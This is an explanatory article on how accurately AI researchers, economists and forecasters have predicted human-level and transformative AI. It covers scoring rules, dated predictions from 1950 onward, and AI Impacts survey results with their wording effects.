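# How accurately AI researchers and economists forecast the pace of transformative AI

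## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish predictions of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. Most forecasters spread their probability over many years, and the date that others quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived.

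By most definitions, transformative AI does not exist as of December 2026, so nobody can yet check forecasts of its arrival against the event. Forecasters also define the event differently, so those who appear to disagree about a date are often predicting different things.

### The events forecasters have in mind

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) defined it in two ways in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the longer definition, AI can qualify in any of three ways. AI systems can do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. They can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks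 that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, can drive the transition directly. Karnofsky acknowledged that both definitions leave much to judgement. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

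Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. It also asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which unaided machines could meet the same standard in every occupation.

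In one survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suspected an effect of wording, and surveys of this kind show several such effects. Anyone who later judges whether AI researchers were early or late will get a different answer depending on which question they use.

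The same label can refer to different events. An older definition of HLMI, which Karnofsky quoted, required only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to a public forecasting survey, HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. The median forecast in the previous year's round was 2030. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2047 must come from who took part and when, but some of it comes from excluding physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

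Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most versions describe AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, collected others, including AI that pursues complex goals without human direction and AI that automates nearly all of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents results from a standing panel, uses an unusually exact definition. It defines AGI as a commercially sold system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050,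 assuming it happens before 2100.

Transformative AI does not require any of these. A system that greatly accelerated a few branches of science could qualify even if it were still poor at most human work.

### What AI can do and what it changes

Very capable AI might exist for years before the economy changes noticeably. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045, and both turn out to be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but opening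 an account requires far less change than reorganising a firm.

A forecast of economic growth contains two forecasts, one of how far AI will advance and one of how that advance will affect growth. For example, two economists could hold nearly opposite views of AI but both forecast growth of 2.8% a year, averaged across outcomes by probability. One thinks rapid AI progress is unlikely (a 20% chance) but would have large effects, with growth of 6% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other thinks rapid progress is likely (an 80% chance) but would have small effects, with growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't.

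Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then asked respondents how likely each was and to forecast growth, employment and inequality in each. Most of the disagreement among experts about the long run was about the effects of highly capable AI, and less of it was about the speed of progress. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

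Accuracy on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the other. In the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems), too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasters differ in what they know. AI researchers follow the technology closely and mostly forecast what it will be able to do. Economists study how earlier technologies spread and mostly forecast AI's effects. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, often on geopolitical questions. Staff at AI companies may see systems before release, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in the answer. Surveys usually include the public for comparison. Karger and colleagues surveyed all of these groups except academic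 AI researchers, and added specialists in AI policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether technical knowledge or forecasting skill should count for more in forecasts of AGI.

### How to score a probability

A forecast can be scored once its question is resolved, meaning settled by a stated rule after the outcome is known. Questions about AGI are awkward to resolve. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Public forecasting sites tend to use criteria that anyone can verify.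 Sarma and colleagues argue that such criteria are narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes the sites' dates earlier. Resolutions can also be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This can be checked once enough questions have resolved, but calibration alone is a weak test. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing useful. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second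 forecast is much more informative, yet it looks worse on calibration because one of the five cardinals given 10% wins, a rate of 20%.

For this reason, evaluators also use scores that reward putting high probability on what happens. Let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if not.

- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

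On both, lower is better. Both are also "strictly proper", which, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain, means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

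*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% instead of 5% raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.98 but raises the logarithmic score from 3.0 to 4.6, and a forecast of zero makes the logarithmic score infinite.

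Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that the combined forecast of users of the site Metaculus scored 0.207 on 64 AI questions. On events that happen 5% of the time, someone who knows only that frequency and always says 5% will average 0.0475, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a certain exam within three years. Ana says 5% and Ben says 25%. The system passes. The table gives their scores for this outcome, their scores if it had not passed, and their average scores over a hundred separate questions on which Ana always says 5% and Ben always says 25%.

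| Outcome | Ana (5%), Brier | Ben (25%), Brier | Ana, logarithmic | Ben, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.9025 | 0.5625 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| The event does not happen | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100 questions, 10 events happen | 0.0925 | 0.1125 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 questions, 25 events happen | 0.2275 | 0.1875 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Ben scores better on the examination question because the event happened and he gave it the higher probability. Someone who said 99% without good reason would have beaten both him and Ana. If events of this kind happen one time in ten, Ana is the better forecaster, but Ben still scores better each time one happens, so it takes many questions to tell who is better. The examination result is some evidence for Ben, since a pass was five times as likely on his view as on Ana's. But a person who answers 25% to every question would get the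 same credit, and exposing that habit would take more questions, including some that resolve "no".

### Judging forecasts of an event that has not happened

With transformative AI there is not even one event. What remains is indirect evidence, of which there are three main kinds.

Some forecasts gave a date that has since passed, which provides the most direct evidence of accuracy. A missed date shows that a forecaster who was certain was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence against one who hedged. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, and a correct forecast of 10% would end the same way nine times in ten. The evidence is also lopsided, because only predictions that were too early can have failed so far, while a prediction of 2150 hasn't yet been tested. A long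 list of expired dates will therefore make forecasters as a group look more over-eager than they may have been.

Intermediate milestones resolve much sooner. Forecasters can predict what score AI systems will reach on a benchmark by December, or how long a task they will be able to complete, and dozens of such forecasts can be scored within a year. Accuracy on these questions shows who has been following technical progress, but not who is right about transformative AI. Two people can expect the same benchmark results next year but disagree about what it would take to transform an economy, and so differ by decades on when it will happen. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute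 found something similar in its 2022 tournament, where accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

Forecasts can also be judged by how they are revised. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. A careful forecaster who expects to raise the probability of a fixed claim, such as "HLMI by 2050", should raise it now, so the direction of later revisions should not be predictable. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people were slow to take in the evidence. It doesn't show that the latest number is right, because forecasters can also overreact or copy one another. Repeated surveys are also hard to compare because different people answer each time. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking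 the same 264 experts and superforecasters one question twice, nine months apart. On a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10, AI's expected impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

### Why forecasters are wrong together

Dozens of resolved milestones are effectively a much smaller sample, because most questions about AI in a given year depend on the same few facts, such as how much computing power companies bought or whether a new training method worked. One unexpectedly fast year makes many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

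Suppose that a year is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that each of ten milestones has a 20% chance of falling in a slow year and an 80% chance in a fast one. An honest forecaster who cannot tell which is coming gives all ten a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who assumes a fast year gives all ten an 80% chance. The gambler averages 0.16 in a fast year, beating the honest forecaster, and 0.52 in a slow one. Over many years the gambler does worse, averaging 0.34, but has roughly an even chance of winning in any single year. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about political questions that all depend on one election, and warn that the leader of a ranking based on such questions may have got there through overconfidence.

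Statisticians express the loss as a smaller effective sample. For *n* questions that share a correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent questions is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). In the invented case ρ is 0.36, so ten milestones carry about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. Published comparisons do not always account for this correlation. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, treats every question as independent in its statistical tests. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the differences between systems, but says the wide range of topics should limit the problem.

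Asking more people does not solve the problem either. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters and people at AI laboratories have friends, reading and incentives in common, so they can make the same mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists underestimated what AI systems would achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each group's four misses could all have come from a single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve.

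## Dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012

Alan Turing made the first well-known dated forecast about machine intelligence, and his date was about 25 years too early. In his "imitation game", now called the Turing test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) expected that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions.

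Machines now meet Turing's standard of fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes. Some versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 did so, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a harder version in which each interrogator talked with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. That result is still in dispute. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) cites both another three-player experiment with a contrasting outcome and a narrower margin for the machines in 15-minute games.

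Few of the forecasts that followed are as easy to check.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines fool 30% of interrogators for five minutes | About 2000 | Happened by 2023–2025 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
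| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |

### The founders' forecasts

In a 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics admired. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". The lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), gave some evidence for these predictions.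 One program could tell the letter A from the letter O, another could prove theorems, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that such successes were "still very few".

The clearest of Simon's four predictions, about chess, came true thirty years after its deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov [citation needed]. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to settle. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Simon stood by all four, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and adding that he would make them again.

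In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Some later accounts date the line to 1965, which would move the deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, argues that the prediction is less sweeping in context. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also reads the essay as an argument about comparative advantage. However, people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines could do every job, because the term refers to what each does relatively best. The context therefore qualifies what Simon predicted about employment, but he was still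 wrong about what machines would be able to do.

The British mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. This assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

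Minsky, another founder of the field, may never have made the most famous prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt Darrach's reporting. Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had hosted him said that Darrach described demonstrations he never saw. But nobody disputes that Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

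### How widely the optimism was shared

Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that many people were unmoved even then. Most early papers on AI gave no timeline, so the famous quotations come from the few researchers who gave one. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

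A poll from 1972 is better evidence, because it did not depend on people volunteering a forecast. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It is unclear who ran the poll, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Of the 67, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism*, also by AI Impacts, puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022. Four decades later, researchers were predicting about as long a wait.

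However, the poll came late. By 1972 the American government had stopped funding machine translation because of poor results, so the answers do not show what researchers thought in 1960. Shannon's is the only clearly sceptical view from an early AI scientist that Muehlhauser found. According to Moravec, John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Most likely, the field's leaders were optimistic in the early 1960s but had become less so by the time of the poll.

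It did not return with the AI boom of the 1980s, which was mostly about "expert systems", programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his 1988 forecast under the year 2010. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. This method assumes that hardware is the only obstacle. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, also relied on hardware trends when he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If five-minute conversations are enough for the test, a computer passed it in 2025, four years earlier than he predicted.

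Sceptics made mistakes too. Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience and using words properly. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book that seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, although programs that learned to play checkers already existed. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* was largely right about the weaknesses of the methods of the day, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus also doubted chess programs, and two years after the report, one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him.

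### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study these forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

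Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and the median when a source reported the views of several experts, so a whole survey became one entry. If a forecaster gave a date only for something slightly less or much more capable than a human, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Phrases such as "during this century" required a judgement call.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions, which was consistent with earlier research on expertise. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level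 AI get no such feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified, and counted everyone labelled "expert authority" as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

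AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong then calculated how far in the future each group's predicted dates were. The table combines his results with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
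|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ considerably, although some contain only a few people. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that were not about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65 entries. For each entry, it recorded the year by which the forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not. This interpretation gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. This supports the common view that the pioneers were unusually optimistic, at least those who published a date.

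The cluster around twenty years is better supported than the claim about experts, but it need not reflect bias. If human-level AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would remain 20 years until it arrived. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2010 could be reasoning correctly. But nobody knows the annual chance, and forty years without success should lower anyone's estimate of it, so an unchanging answer is still mildly suspicious. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but forecasters made most of them within twenty years of one another, too short a period for much change.

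### Who makes predictions, and which ones get published

People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and the most hopeful AI researchers are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts' predicted dates are therefore probably too early. AGI researchers' dates are about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, which gives a rough upper limit on this effect within the field. The effect could be much smaller, since AGI researchers may know something their colleagues do not.

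Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to be published. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 150 years. The way people collect predictions can add to this bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Armstrong's first write-up, *ai timeline predictions are we getting better*, similarly mentions that many people in the early days of computing said AI was impossible, but do not appear on his graph because they gave no date.

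Surveys should be less affected by the bias toward publishing exciting predictions, because people answer them whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar people. The survey median was later than the public statements in three cases (by 7, 11 and 23 years), two years earlier in one, and within the expected range in the other three. AI Impacts estimates from this that the bias makes the median published date too early by less than a decade.

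The MIRI collection also draws on a small social circle. By Muehlhauser's count, 18 of the 65 entries come from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 come from interviews by Alexander Kruel. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created.

Wishful thinking seems to matter less. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly coined the term "Maes-Garreau law" for the idea that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just before they die. If so, older forecasters should predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The original evidence for the law concerned uploading minds to computers,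 which might save the forecaster's life, and according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

### What expired predictions can show

The early failures show that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field. Simon based his confidence on working programs, but he wrongly assumed that the remaining problems were about as hard as the ones already solved. Anyone who now uses an impressive new system to predict a date for human-level AI needs a reason to think that this assumption holds better today.

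These failed predictions do not show how far off today's forecasters are. Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from many kinds of old long-range forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* but mostly could not, because the forecasts were vague, hard to check, or did not include a level of confidence. The AI predictions have the same faults. Even in the 1972 poll, respondents were apparently not asked how sure they were, so nobody can tell whether those who said "within 20 years" were certain or thought it slightly more likely than not.

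Most of the forecasts in the MIRI collection have not yet been tested, since their median date under Armstrong's coding is 2030. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that individual forecasts must often be wrong by decades, because they disagree by that much, but that the whole set may still be informative.

Adding a decade or two to an expert's date to correct for the selection effects is as untested as the forecasts themselves, because AI Impacts estimated those effects by comparing groups of forecasters with one another rather than with what happened. Researchers' dates for HLMI also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while this correction would move them later.

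## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

The most recent large survey with published forecast dates from AI researchers took place in October 2023. AI Impacts ran it, after earlier surveys in 2016 and 2022. It ran a fourth in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* about its methods still described the results as "coming soon". In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is an opinion about policy rather than a forecast.

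Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has since surveyed a more clearly defined population, researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, and its 2023 survey covered five conferences and a journal. In 2022, 738 people took part (17% of those contacted), and in 2023, 2,778 did (15%).

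| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait from survey | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Wait from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The 2022 wait comes from *2022 ai expert survey results*, an early write-up that put the date at 2059 rather than 2060. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved later by 28 years. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016, and the dates for 15 of them had moved later.

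### How AI Impacts combines the answers

The 2047 date comes from a calculation, not from a typical respondent. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that every respondent has a probability for every year. It then averages those probabilities year by year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI is feasible by year *t*, the combined forecast for *n* respondents is

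*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

A few respondents give enormous numbers, so averaging the years themselves would not work. In 2023, the mean estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

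The choice between a mean and a median makes more difference. Many respondents put the probability of full automation by 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%, so the mean falls in between, where there are few answers. The mean also continues to reflect a minority's doubts far into the future, so the combined forecast does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski instead took the median and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

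The disagreement remains under all of these methods. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Two effects of wording

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within a fixed number of years. A person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions. The table shows the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

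| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability typically gave it a 50% chance within 40. When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers separately, the 50% forecast was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The published forecast of 24 years blends the two. If the survey had used only one wording, the forecast date would have been around 2040 or 2057.

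The effect also appears for events less sweeping than HLMI. The median chance given for full automation of the retail salesperson's job by 2043 was 50%, yet about 85% of the people who named a year put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. Levermore (2023), who reviewed the 2016 survey's shorter-range forecasts, reports that its respondents also gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years under one wording and 30% under the other. The pattern is less regular for narrow tasks. In Levermore's sample of ten, naming a probability led to later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

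The difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still. In all three surveys, researchers put full automation of occupations more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two definitions are close. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. However, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions.

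Other features of the questionnaire may contribute. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

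As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the forecast for HLMI than to the one for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because matching people in one research area falls far short of doing every task.

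Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its later date for full automation, or both. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### A 13-year shift in one year

The 2022 survey closed in early August 2022, and the 2023 survey opened fourteen months later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier from one survey to the next. The change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0001), so sampling error does not explain it. The wider range of publication venues in the 2023 survey does not explain it either, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

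So researchers did change their minds. The 738 specialists surveyed first gave a date of 2060, and fourteen months later a sample nearly four times as large gave 2047. The dates are 13 years apart, so at least one must be a poor estimate. Surveying more people shows more clearly what researchers think, but it does not make them better informed about the future.

The same surveys suggest that the year's progress did not surprise researchers much, which makes such a large revision harder to justify. For the 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The forecast times to HLMI and full automation, which had been 37 and 142 years, both fell by about 35%. Equal proportional cuts to such different numbers look more like a general change of mood than a new estimate of the remaining work.

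The shift looks smaller when expressed as a probability. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and a straight line between those points gives about 56% by 2060. The real curve flattens over time, so the figure is higher, perhaps 60%. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. When people spread their probability over a century, a modest change of opinion can move the median by more than a decade, so a difference of a few years between two surveys means little.

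### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore checked some of the answers by looking for public evidence that AI had done the tasks respondents thought would be feasible within five and a half years. He allowed the extra year because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it.

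He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. He estimated from the medians of the experts' answers that they had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.2 times as long (0.25) or if their expected times had been shorter by the same factor (0.24). On this evidence, researchers in 2016 were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the overall pace.

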